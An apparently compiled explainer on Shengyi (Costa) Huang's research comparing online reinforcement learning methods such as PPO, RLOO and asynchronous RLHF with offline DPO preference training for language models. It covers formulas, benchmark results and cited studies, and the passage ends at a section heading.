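# Shengyi (Costa) Huang on online reinforcement learning and offline preference training for language models

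## How do online and offline training differ, and where has Huang written about them?

Developers who turn a raw language model into an assistant usually finish with preference training, in which the model learns from judgments about which answers are better. In offline training, developers collect a fixed set of answers and judgments beforehand, and the model learns only from that set. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers as it learns, a second model or a checking program scores them, and each round of scores determines the next update. Online training gives the model feedback on its current answers, but it takes far more computation, is harder to run, and can go wrong in more ways.

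Shengyi (Costa) Huang is a reinforcement learning engineer who has worked on both online and offline training, first at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open-source machine learning software, and then at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute. Most of Huang's comparisons are between direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard offline method, and either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a later, simpler online method. DPO and PPO share a mathematical objective, which comes from an older three-step procedure.

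### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe it in full in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in example responses, here summaries that people wrote. Afterward, it can do the task in roughly the right format.

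Step two produces a reward model. Various models write responses to the same prompt, and human labelers say which of two they prefer. That gives a preference pair, with one chosen response and one rejected response. Developers then copy the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. For one pair the loss is

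loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a coin toss, and the loss falls as the gap widens in the right direction. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons.

In step three, reinforcement learning begins. The language model in training is now the "policy", the field's word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which in this case are responses. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes responses to prompts, and learns to increase the reward

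R = r − β·KL

Here r is the reward model's score, KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05, so a KL of 20 subtracts one point of reward. The penalty matters because a reward model only roughly approximates human preferences, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Without the penalty, a policy can drift toward strange text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call overoptimization.

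This third step uses PPO to train the policy. The policy generates a batch of responses (512 in the setup of Huang and colleagues), and the reward model gives each finished response one score. A single score for a whole summary gives little information about which tokens affected it, so PPO also uses a value model, a network that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens more probable if they led to a better result than predicted, and less probable if they led to a worse one.

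PPO also limits how much the policy can change on one batch. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated it. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising a good token's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad token's ratio below 0.8 does not improve the objective further until the policy generates a new batch.

A plain implementation holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the SFT model used to compute the KL term. The policy and value model are being trained, so they need extra memory for gradients and optimizer data. Huang and colleagues write that training usually loads "3-4 models", and in their runs with 6.9 billion parameters they moved the reward model and the frozen SFT model to CPU memory. The policy also has to generate text throughout training, one token at a time.

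### How DPO avoids the reward model

DPO came out in May 2023. Its inventors started from the same objective, R = r − β·KL, and found a way to optimize it on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no generation. Nathan Lambert, who later led AI2's Tülu 3 project with Huang among the co-authors, goes through the algebra in a chapter of an online book on RLHF. As Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, shows, the policy that maximizes R for a given reward r has an exact formula:

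π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the probability that the SFT model gives to response y for prompt x, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

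The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π* then gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β·[log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

The log-ratio of a response is log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)], which is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the SFT model and negative if it has made it less probable. Multiplied by β, the log-ratio acts as a reward score, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. The margin is the difference between the two responses' scores.

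Suppose β = 0.05, and training has moved the log-ratio of the chosen response to +2 and that of the rejected response to −2. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about 7.4 times less probable. The margin is 0.05 × (2 − (−2)) = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, the loss is about 0.60. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69, so a large shift in probabilities has reduced the loss by a fairly small amount. With β = 0.1, the same shift would have reduced it to about 0.51. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the SFT model to reach the same loss.

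A DPO run needs only the policy and the frozen SFT model. Developers can compute the SFT model's probabilities in advance and then unload that model, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training. The lost probability goes to other responses that are not in the dataset and that nobody has judged. Lambert says the practical effect is poorly understood, but gives it as one possible reason why online methods can do better. The other main possible explanation is that DPO usually learns from responses written by earlier or different models. Lambert also thinks that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm, which is a reason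 for caution about claims that either method is better.

### Online and on-policy

"Online" refers to when sampling and feedback happen, and "on-policy" refers to which model wrote the data, though people often use the terms interchangeably. On the podcast TalkRL, Arash Ahmadian, who was presenting an online method called RLOO, defined offline training as training with no sampling and no feedback along the way, and he included DPO in that group. Data are on-policy if the current version of the policy wrote them, and off-policy if an older version or another model did. A textbook PPO run is both online and on-policy and a textbook DPO run is neither, which is probably why people came to confuse the two terms.

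Training can be offline even when the model writes its own training data. In 2024 a team from Hugging Face and Numina, a group that builds open AI for mathematics, won a competition with a model named NuminaMath. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* also describes a side experiment. The team had its own SFT model write four solutions to each problem, then labeled each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the known one. It then trained the model on that fixed set with KTO, an offline loss that uses single good or bad examples instead of pairs. The team called this "on-policy KTO" because the model had written its own training data. The training was still offline because the sampling ended before it began, and strictly speaking the data stopped being on-policy after the first update. The method added a few percentage points on the team's internal tests,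 but the team ran out of time to apply it to the winning model. The team had also tried PPO and RLOO. It saw promising reward curves but no significant gain in performance, and gave up on both because generating text made each trial slow.

The reverse case, online but off-policy, is more common than it looks. In the PPO setup that Huang and colleagues used, the policy takes four updates on each batch. Only the first uses data from the current policy. By the fourth, the policy has changed three times since it generated the batch, and PPO limits the probability ratio to keep this safe. Asynchronous training, the subject of a later paper that Huang co-wrote, is even more off-policy because the policy learns from one batch while an older copy of it generates the next.

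Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO changes the loss, the source of the training responses and when they are generated, and PPO also uses a separate reward model. If PPO performs better, that result alone cannot show which of these differences was responsible. Online DPO helps separate these effects because it keeps the DPO loss but applies it to fresh responses from the policy.

### Huang's work, and who led it

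Huang worked on game AI before language models. A profile from Huang's PhD at Drexel University lists game AI as a research field, along with CleanRL, a library that implements each reinforcement learning algorithm in a single readable file. It also links the code for "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", a 2022 post that Huang wrote with four co-authors about the small coding choices that determine whether PPO works. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a study of seven open-source training frameworks, cites the post. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) covered the same kind of details for language models. They examined the code from OpenAI's first RLHF paper, published in 2019, and rebuilt it with current software.

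Despite this background, Huang's first paper on training language models used DPO rather than an online method. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), on which Huang was seventh of 14 authors, describes a chat model with 7 billion parameters built without any human labels. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. Their preference data covered 64,000 prompts, each with responses from four different models and a GPT-4 rating for every response. They used the top-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. DPO on these pairs was therefore offline and off-policy. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

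Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, which counts wins against a fixed baseline model, Llama 2 Chat won slightly more often, 92.7% to 90.6%. Zephyr also beat Xwin-LM 7B, a PPO-trained model of the same size that scored 6.19 on MT-Bench, but this is weak evidence for DPO over PPO because the two models also differ in starting point and data. GPT-4 also graded both benchmarks, so Zephyr may have gained from having learned GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues reported that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at math and coding, and that they had trained it for helpfulness without considering safety. They also found that DPO failed badly when they skipped the SFT step.

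Huang kept working with preference data that AI systems had produced. Hugging Face lists Huang first of seven authors on the 2024 post "Constitutional AI with Open LLMs". In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The original and the rewrite can then serve as a preference pair. Huang is also a likely co-author of the NuminaMath post, which appears among Huang's articles on Hugging Face, though others led that project.

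Hugging Face links ten papers to Huang's profile, five of them about language models. Huang led one of the five, the N+ paper of March 2024, and was second author on Michael Noukhovitch's paper on asynchronous training later that year. These two contain most of the direct comparisons of online and offline training. The other three are Zephyr and two large AI2 projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The reference list of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists Huang fourth on the Tülu 3 paper, after Lambert, Jacob Morrison and Valentina Pyatkin. OLMo 2 was a team effort. Both AI2 projects used DPO and then added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

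Much of the record is software and its documentation. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists Huang as a maintainer of TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training and reinforcement learning. A 2024 Hugging Face post by Huang and Ahmadian introduced RLOO to TRL's users. AI2's equivalent codebase is open-instruct. An automated summary of Huang's contributions to it, by Exceeds AI, starts in October 2024 with ways to reduce the memory that DPO needs and moves on to PPO and checkable rewards in 2025. Such a summary can give the wrong contributions prominence, but the order fits the published work.

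Huang has since left AI2 for Periodic Labs, a startup that builds AI scientists and automated laboratories. Its 2025 launch announcement, *Accelerate science*, lists Huang on the founding team.

Nearly all of this is joint work, and a sentence in a paper with six or more authors is poor evidence of what one of them thinks. The best source for Huang's own views is a series of Bluesky threads from January to May 2025. In them, Huang (2025) posted training curves from AI2, compared PPO with GRPO, a newer online method, and described both failed and successful runs.

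## Does a separate reward model with online RL beat DPO?

A separate reward model with online RL probably beats DPO, but Huang's paper tests only part of this claim. In the N+ paper of March 2024, Huang and colleagues found that a separate reward model judged summaries more accurately than a DPO-trained policy did. They did not report win rates for DPO's summaries. Other groups have compared the finished models, and online training has usually won, by margins from under one point to about thirty points on different benchmarks.

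### The summarization experiment

The team trained open language models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using sizes of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's original project had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate for SFT, reward modeling and PPO. They repeated their runs with four random seeds, some of which failed. They trained each reward model on a single pass through about 93,000 preference pairs. PPO then ran for a million episodes (an episode is one summary, written and scored), or about eight and a half passes through the training posts.

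A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the summary that the human labeler preferred, so random guessing would get 0.5. The reward models averaged 0.628 at 1B, 0.669 at 2.8B and 0.689 at 6.9B. The test was hard because the validation pairs covered 241 different match-ups of summary writers, while the training pairs covered only 47. On one batch of validation data, the 1B model scored 0.508.

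The team used GPT-3.5 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones for the same posts. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B PPO model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, and longer summaries won more often, so part of that win rate may reflect GPT-3.5's bias toward length. PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length.

### Detail 19

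The paper is a numbered list of implementation details, and Detail 19 compares explicit reward models with DPO. The team trained DPO models on the same preference pairs, in the same order and with the same settings as the reward models, and set β to 0.05 to match PPO. A DPO policy's log-ratios serve as an implicit reward. On validation data, this implicit reward gave the preferred summary the higher score less often than the explicit reward model did, at all three model sizes and across all four seeds. Huang and colleagues plotted the gap but did not give DPO's accuracies as numbers. They concluded only that DPO's implicit reward modeling "may not be equivalent to the regular explicit reward modeling".

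They suspected three causes. The reward model's loss applies only at the end-of-text token, after the model has read the whole summary, while DPO's loss applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains β, which the reward model's loss lacks. DPO may also be harder to optimize, because it can change a reward only by changing the probabilities of many tokens.

A reward gap of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence that one summary is better, since σ(2) is about 0.88. To produce that gap in DPO with β = 0.05, the two summaries' log-ratios must differ by 2/0.05 = 40. The median chosen and rejected summaries in this dataset are 32 and 30 tokens long. If the chosen summary's log-ratio rises by 20 and the rejected one's falls by 20, the average token in the chosen summary becomes almost twice as probable, and the average token in the rejected one about half as probable. Many tokens in a fluent summary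 are already too probable to double. An explicit reward model can produce the same gap more easily by adjusting its linear head, the added layer that outputs the score.

The team did not test any of these explanations, and asked for "more research on how DPO's loss systematically affects RM accuracies". Huang led the project, but the paper's list of contributions does not credit Detail 19 to anyone, so it is best read as the team's joint view.

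Later work supports the finding, with some limits. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained reward models with DPO's implicit ones on chat and summarization data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new data from the same source as the training set, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and DPO lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most. Unlike Huang's team, Lin and colleagues tuned the settings for each method, and the learning rate they chose for DPO was one-fifth of the reward model's. Some of the gap in Detail 19 could therefore come from a learning rate that did not suit DPO. However, Huang's validation set also included unfamiliar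 summary writers, and that kind of change in the data hurt DPO's accuracy in Lin's tests.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. They trained explicit reward models on the representations of all the tokens in a response, instead of only the last one, and the gap remained, which counts against the first of the three suspected causes. They argue that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. DPO raises the reward of a chosen response by making its tokens more probable. A paraphrase uses different tokens, which may become less probable as a result, so its reward can stay flat or fall. An explicit reward model scores a representation that tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

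In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. The gap was much smaller on ordinary chat data, where explicit models scored 0.752 and implicit ones 0.646. When the researchers tested the same models on math and code, the implicit ones scored higher, 0.720 to 0.621. Huang's validation data are closer to the first two tests, with the same task in different words, so Detail 19 fits this account, but these results don't show that DPO's reward is worse everywhere.

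### Does a more accurate reward give better summaries?

A more accurate reward model is useful only if training against it improves what the policy writes. In two of the 1B PPO runs in Huang's paper, KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 reduced their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. The runs still achieved higher total reward, which PPO is meant to maximize, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The team found words run together without spaces in the output, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

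This is overoptimization, and the reward model probably contributed to it. Huang and colleagues compared the reward models' preferences with GPT-3.5's. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it on 73% and 77% of pairs, but the 1B model agreed on only about 40%. A policy trained against a 1B reward model is therefore learning from a scorer that disagrees with the final judge more often than not. Huang and colleagues do not link this disagreement to the overoptimization.

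The paper has no DPO win rate to set beside PPO's 80%. It does have sample outputs from both methods, each with a score from a 6.9B reward model. On a post by someone with unwanted feelings for a friend, PPO's summary scores higher at every size:

| Model size | PPO summary | DPO summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.87 | 1.35 |
| 2.8B | 3.05 | −2.97 |
| 6.9B | 3.03 | 2.56 |

The 2.8B DPO summary is bad because it repeats itself until it hits the length limit. Otherwise, these scores are weak evidence, since PPO trained its policies to score well with reward models learned from the same preference data. The human reference summary for this post scores −1.66, lower than five of the six model summaries in the table.

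Lin and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether the choice of reward affects a model's output. They started with a 2B model trained with DPO and ran two more rounds. In each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward ranked them, and they trained the model on those rankings with DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% when they used its own implicit reward, and to 13.9% when they used a separate reward model. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the gain came without PPO and supports the practical point behind Detail 19.

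### Direct comparisons of online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) isolated the effect of fresh data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss for online and offline training. This loss, IPO, is a close relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. The offline runs used a fixed dataset, while the online runs used the policy's own responses, ranked by a preference model trained on that same dataset. The team used a much larger model instead of human judges to label the data and determine the win rates.

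Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence on four datasets, including the summarization data that Huang used, and reached a higher peak on each. Both overoptimized when run long enough, so DPO-style methods are also prone to the problem that ruined the 1B runs. The comparison matched the methods on KL rather than compute, and online training uses more compute.

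The same study limits what we can conclude from Detail 19. Like Huang's team, Tang and colleagues found that a separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than an offline policy did. But among the offline runs, a policy's accuracy had almost no correlation with its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though their accuracy on the fixed dataset was around 50% or below. So a DPO policy's poor ranking doesn't show that it writes badly. An accurate reward model may still help train a policy, as in Lin's experiment.

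Ivison, Wang and colleagues at AI2 and the University of Washington compared DPO and PPO, both of which Huang had used, on a broader set of tasks in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They trained a 13B chat model with each method on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall average on every dataset, but the margin ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points and averaged only 0.7. PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

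The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset. The SFT model scored 56.8 before preference training, so a poor dataset could make it worse. Better reward models did not reliably improve PPO's results. More varied training data raised a 13B reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it averaged 61.6 instead of 62.2. Moving to a 70B reward model with the original data raised grade-school math accuracy from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6. For a developer with limited time, these results favor finding better preference data before setting up PPO.

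### Why online training might win

It is puzzling in theory that online RL with a separate reward model could beat DPO, because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. So if online training does better in practice, at least one of those assumptions must not hold.

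Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging is easier than writing, which they call a generation-verification gap. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Like Huang, they used Pythia models and Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss both online and offline so that a change of optimizer could not explain the result. They found more support for the generation-verification gap than for the other explanations they considered, including better regularization.

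Razin and colleagues accept that this might explain why finished RLHF models are better, but show that it cannot explain the accuracy gap in Detail 19, because a DPO model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward models picked out correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit ones, but could not generate any.

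Another explanation is coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses a policy might give. Song and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods like DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy could produce. Online RL needs coverage only of policies close to the starting model. The difference comes from the KL penalty, which online methods compute on the policy's own responses, so the penalty rises when the policy drifts away from the starting model. DPO uses only the responses in the dataset, so it can miss that drift.

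Tang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the coverage idea. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained an offline model on it. The offline model had then seen the same responses, but it improved little on most datasets. This suggests that collecting a more varied dataset would not be enough to close the gap, though it does not contradict the proof, which concerns all possible responses.

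*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that either method can have the advantage when models are misspecified, meaning they cannot represent the true reward or the best policy however much data they get. If only the policy is misspecified, RLHF has the advantage because it can still learn the true reward and train the best policy the model can represent. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO can win because it doesn't use one. When the reward model and policy have the same limitations, online DPO can beat both RLHF and standard DPO. The paper also proves that RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO when the true reward depends on only a few features, although Razin and colleagues note that the proof relies on an unusual form of reward model. In Huang's experiment, the reward model and policy were the same size and started from the same SFT model, so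 theory gives no strong reason to expect either method to win.

### Fresh responses without PPO

PPO differs from DPO in several ways, and the N+ paper cannot separate their effects. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so. The team, mostly at Meta, trained an 8B Llama model with DPO and varied how often the copy that generated responses received the latest weights. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout, online DPO updated the copy at every step, and "semi-online" DPO updated it every few steps. They also ran GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. For chat, a separate reward model scored the responses in every run, including the offline one. For math, a program checked the answers.

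| Training method | Steps between updates of the generating copy | Chat: AlpacaEval win rate | Math: Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Even with a separate reward model, offline DPO scored about 30 points lower than online DPO on chat. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, so the gain did not depend on replacing the DPO loss with a conventional RL objective. The chat scores may be somewhat inflated because the reward model tended to score long answers higher and responses grew longer during online training, although this version of AlpacaEval corrects for length.

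These results support Huang's interest in online training more than they support PPO. They also suggest that the responses need not come from the latest version of the model. On math, updating the copy that generates responses only once every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step, but on chat the same interval made training unstable.

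## What does online training cost, and how did Huang try to cut it?

Online training usually produces a better model than DPO does, but it needs more memory, because PPO keeps four models loaded, and more time, because the policy generates new responses throughout training. In 2024, Huang worked with co-authors on RLOO (June), which saves memory, and asynchronous training (October), which saves time.

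### How RLOO replaces the value model

In RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, the policy writes several responses to one prompt. Each response gets a reward from the reward model, minus the KL penalty. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, whereas PPO uses its value model's prediction.

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8. For the first response, the other three average 5, so its advantage (its reward minus its baseline) is −4. The others' advantages are −2.67, 1.33 and 5.33. Training then makes the last two responses more probable and the first two less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Each response's baseline excludes its own reward because a high-scoring response would otherwise raise its own baseline. If the baseline were the average of all four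 rewards, the advantages would be −3, −2, 1 and 4, each three-quarters as large.

The English post appears under Hugging Face's name, but a Chinese translation, *将强化学习重新引入 RLHF*, lists Huang and Ahmadian as its authors. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation says that Huang contributed the method to the TRL library and that Shirin Yamani later reworked the code. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* still lists RLOO as a stable trainer, alongside DPO and GRPO.

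In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere make the case for training language models with RLOO, which they adapted from a 2019 method. They argue that PPO's inventors designed it for agents that start out behaving at random, where one bad update can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. A value model makes updates steadier still, but its predictions are partly wrong, and the policy learns from those errors.

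The team tested this with a PPO setting called λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions rather than the reward a response earned. PPO reached higher rewards the less it relied on the predictions. Turning off clipping, which limits the size of PPO's updates, also did no harm. RLOO goes further and treats the whole response as one action, so every token in it gets the same advantage.

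### Savings and win rates

Huang and Ahmadian report that RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast with a 1B model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9B model. RLOO drops the value model, one of PPO's four models. This can save so much memory because the value model is one of the two being trained, and those need the most memory. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 training libraries, similarly estimates that dropping the value model saves about half of training memory. But RLOO needs at least two responses to every prompt, so the policy must generate more text for the same number of prompts.

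To test the code, Huang and Ahmadian started from the SFT and reward models of Huang's N+ paper and had GPT-4 compare the new summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred the 1B RLOO model's summaries 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the SFT model's. The figure was 78.7% for the 6.9B RLOO model with two responses per prompt. PPO had reached nearly 80% in the N+ paper, but that paper used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

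They also write that RLOO "consistently outperforms" offline methods like DPO, though their text gives no win rate for DPO. The best support for the claim is in the work of Ahmadian and colleagues, who trained 7B-class models with each method on summarization and on a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the datasets' own responses:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
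|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO beat DPO in all six comparisons, so "consistently" is fair. But the margin ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points and was smallest with Llama, the stronger starting model.

PPO's dialogue scores look too low to be representative. With Llama, PPO scored 30 points below DPO, whereas Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on all five datasets they tested. PPO's dialogue responses also averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. The table is therefore better evidence that RLOO beats DPO than that RLOO beats a well-tuned PPO.

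### Why RLOO discarded up to 40% of its data

Huang and Ahmadian end by warning about numerical stability. TRL's version of RLOO reuses PPO's loss, including its ratio of probabilities under the new and old policies. The policy has not changed just after generation, so this ratio should be exactly 1.

In practice the ratio isn't exactly 1, because the code that generates text and the code that trains on it do the arithmetic slightly differently. The difference is large in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training that keeps only two or three significant digits. In the post's example of two short responses, the ratios for single tokens ranged from 0.89 to 1.09 in bf16 and from 0.99 to 1.01 in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer precision. In 32-bit, they were almost exactly 1.

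PPO checks each token's ratio separately, and errors of this size fit inside its usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. RLOO checks one ratio for the whole response, which is the product of all the token ratios, so the errors compound. Huang and Ahmadian found that clipping discarded about 3% of the data in a PPO batch and 20–40% in an RLOO batch. In theory, RLOO should have lost nothing when it took a single update per batch. Taking more updates per batch did not change the discarded share much, so they attributed the loss to rounding rather than real changes in the policy.

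Their example of the problem contains a mistake. It gives the second response a ratio of 12.19, far outside the clipping limits, but the calculation includes ten tokens from the generation side and only nine from the training side. The tenth token had a probability of about 8%, so omitting it from one side inflates the ratio about thirteenfold. With nine tokens on each side, the ratio is about 0.98, which clipping would not change.

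The 3% and 20–40% figures are separate measurements from training runs, and rounding could plausibly explain them. In the bf16 example, the token ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the error over a 32-token summary is about 0.05 × √32, or 0.28, which would put nearly half the summaries outside the limits. Clipping discards only the good responses above the upper limit and the bad ones below the lower limit, which would be roughly a quarter of the batch. PPO discards much less because it clips individual tokens, and a single token would need an error of about four standard deviations to reach either limit.

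The problem comes from TRL's implementation more than from RLOO itself. In Lambert's online book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard RLOO formula has no probability ratio, so there is nothing to clip. Hugging Face's documentation still describes a clipped ratio for the whole response.

The mismatch has become more important since 2024, because developers now usually generate text with one program and train with another. Lambert explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, since they differ in low-level GPU code, precision and how they split a model across GPUs. A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's probability, up to a fixed cap. A token that the generating program made too probable then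 counts for less, and the cap prevents any one token from dominating the update. The cap introduces a small bias, but a token whose ratio exceeds it still contributes to training, whereas PPO's clipping can remove that contribution.

### Generating and training at the same time

RLOO saves memory, but in ordinary online training the policy still has to stop learning while it generates. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to avoid this wait. Noukhovitch proposed the idea, led the project and ran the summarization experiments. According to the paper's list of contributions, Huang wrote the code for the large-scale experiments and ran them. Huang also wrote key code for asynchronous training and suggested building on Cleanba, an earlier reinforcement learning system Huang had led.

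Programs built for training are slow at generating text. In the team's test with a 7B model, vLLM, a program built for generation, was 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library. Developers can give vLLM its own GPUs, but if generation and training alternate, one group of GPUs is always idle.

Asynchronous training keeps both groups of GPUs busy. While the generating GPUs produce a new batch with the current weights, the training GPUs update the policy on the previous batch. The training GPUs then send the new weights to the generating GPUs and start on the batch that has just finished. The policy therefore always trains on responses generated by a version one step older.

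### How old can the responses be?

To measure the effect of stale data, the team had the policy generate N mini-batches of 512 summaries at once, then updated it once on each mini-batch. With N = 1, every update uses fresh responses, while with N = 64, the last update uses responses from a policy 63 updates old. Every run used about 130,000 summaries in total. The team used a large reward model from Huang's N+ project instead of human judges to label the preference data and determine the win rates.

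PPO's win rate fell as N rose, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. At any given KL divergence from the SFT model, the win rate was about the same for every N, so stale data seemed to slow PPO down more than it changed what PPO learned.

The team then compared PPO with RLOO and with online DPO, in which the policy wrote two responses to each prompt and the reward model ranked them. PPO was the best method at N = 1, but both PPO and RLOO got much worse as the data got older, even though the team had modified RLOO to handle old data. Online DPO was the most robust to old data. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate than the others at a lower KL, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

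One possible reason is that online DPO trained on two responses per prompt, while the other methods trained on one. The team tested this with a baseline that also generated two responses and then did supervised fine-tuning on the better one. It also performed worse when trained on old data, so Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from DPO's direct contrast between a better and a worse response. DPO's inventors also derived its loss for a fixed dataset, so it doesn't require the current policy to have generated the pair, which may help too.

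Larger policies lost less performance when trained on older data. With online DPO, the 410M policy did clearly worse at N = 16 and N = 32, while the 2.8B policy was still close to its best at N = 64. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization but did not reduce the performance lost from training on older data.

### How much time did it save?

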